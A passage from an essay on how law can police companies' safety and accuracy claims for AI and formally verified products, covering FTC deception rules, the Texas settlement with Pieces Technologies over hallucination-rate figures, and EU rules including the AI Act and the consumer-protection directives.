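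Sellers also choose the wording. Under the Common Criteria, the seller writes the Security Target and pays the evaluation laboratory. A regulator can limit the seller's control by fixing the questions on the form, requiring software to generate the answers where it can, and having somebody independent check the rest. Fixed wording isn't enough if the standard is too weak, as with Windows 2000, which met a standard profile that required too little. The buyer therefore has to decide which property matters before reading what the seller proved.

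A final objection is that a company might publish its assumptions instead of improving its product. Our robot's manufacturer could print "nobody runs" on the page, put up a sign and do nothing more. But the page makes the alternative easy to see. The runner in the original example and the robot together cover 9 metres before the robot stops, so cameras that detected people 10 metres away would let it stop in time. An inspector who knows this can ask what such cameras cost. Even so, the objection is largely right unless a regulator also sets a maximum for the overall risk, which the manufacturer would have to improve the robot or the warehouse to meet.

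### American law on deceptive claims

A voluntary disclosure form puts honest companies at a disadvantage, because a competitor can leave it blank and reveal nothing embarrassing. Several existing laws could change that, although none was written for mathematical proofs.

In the United States, section 5 of the Federal Trade Commission Act bans deceptive business practices. Under Federal Trade Commission (FTC) policy dating from the 1980s, a claim or omission is deceptive if it is likely to mislead customers acting reasonably about something that matters to their decision. When a company addresses a particular group, the FTC considers how a reasonable member of that group would understand the claim. This is a sensible way to judge the phrase "formal safety guarantees" in the robot arm paper's abstract. The phrase could be acceptable in a journal for roboticists but deceptive in a brochure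 for warehouse managers.

Companies need a reasonable basis for factual claims before they make them. If an advertisement refers to a certain kind of evidence, as in "tests prove", the company must have that evidence. On that principle, a company that advertises a product as "mathematically proven safe" should have a proof that the whole product is safe, not just one component. Any qualification has to be clear and conspicuous, so a list of assumptions on another website is unlikely to correct a misleading headline.

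### The Texas settlement over accuracy figures

In 2024, the Texas attorney general applied such rules to a technical figure. Pieces Technologies, which sells software that uses AI to summarise patients' records, had advertised a "severe hallucination rate" of less than 1 per 100,000, according to Fierce Healthcare's *Texas attorney general, Pieces Technologies settle allegations of inaccurate generative AI advertising*. The attorney general alleged that the company's figures were "likely inaccurate" and might have deceived hospitals.

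The error rate means little unless the company says whether it is per summary or per sentence. Fierce Healthcare reports that the company had produced more than 5.4 million summaries. One severe error per 100,000 summaries would mean about 54 severe errors. If the rate were per sentence and each summary had 20 sentences, there would be about 1,080. A hospital would also need to know what counts as "severe" and who looked for the errors.

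Kelley Drye's *The Eyes of Texas are on AI* reports that Pieces' settlement with the Texas AG requires the company to explain clearly and conspicuously what its metrics mean or have an outside auditor substantiate them. Mondaq's *Generative AI Healthcare Company Settles with Texas AG over Product Safety* adds that Pieces must disclose, in its marketing, known risks of error and the method behind its figures. If applied to Amazon's chatbot checks, the same terms would have required an explanation of what "99% accuracy" measured.

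The settlement is a weak precedent. It binds only Pieces and, as The HIPAA Journal notes, carries no fine. It was a voluntary assurance, so no court decided whether the figures were wrong. In Becker's Hospital Review's *Company resolves AI ad dispute with Texas AG*, Pieces complains that the attorney general's press release "dangerously misrepresents" the agreement. The Texas Attorney General had written that an investigation "found that Pieces made deceptive claims", which is stronger than the "likely inaccurate" further down in the release.

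### European rules

The European Union's AI Act comes closest to requiring a page like the robot's. Providers of high-risk AI systems will have to prepare technical documentation for the authorities and instructions for the businesses that use them. The instructions must include the system's intended purpose, its level of accuracy and the metrics behind it, and any known or foreseeable circumstances that could affect that level, which for the robot would include a wet floor.

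Companies do not have to comply yet. The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026) reports that the EU has postponed the duties for high-risk systems to December 2027 and August 2028. The instructions also go to business users, not the public, so newspaper readers would still depend on the company's announcements.

The Unfair Commercial Practices Directive already covers advertising to consumers. It bans misleading statements, including factually correct ones whose overall presentation deceives people. It also bans leaving out important information or presenting it unclearly or too late. Courts and authorities can require a company to produce evidence for its factual claims. Because the directive protects only consumers, it would cover a self-driving car advertised to private buyers but not a robot sold to a warehouse. A separate, narrower directive deals with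 misleading advertising to businesses.

A 2024 EU amendment also bans companies from making an environmental claim about an entire product when the claim concerns only one aspect of it. Member states were due to apply the amendment from 27 September 2026. Under this rule, a manufacturer can't call a shoe "made with recycled material" if only the box is recycled. Lawmakers could use almost the same wording to stop companies from calling a whole product "formally verified" when the proofs cover only one component.
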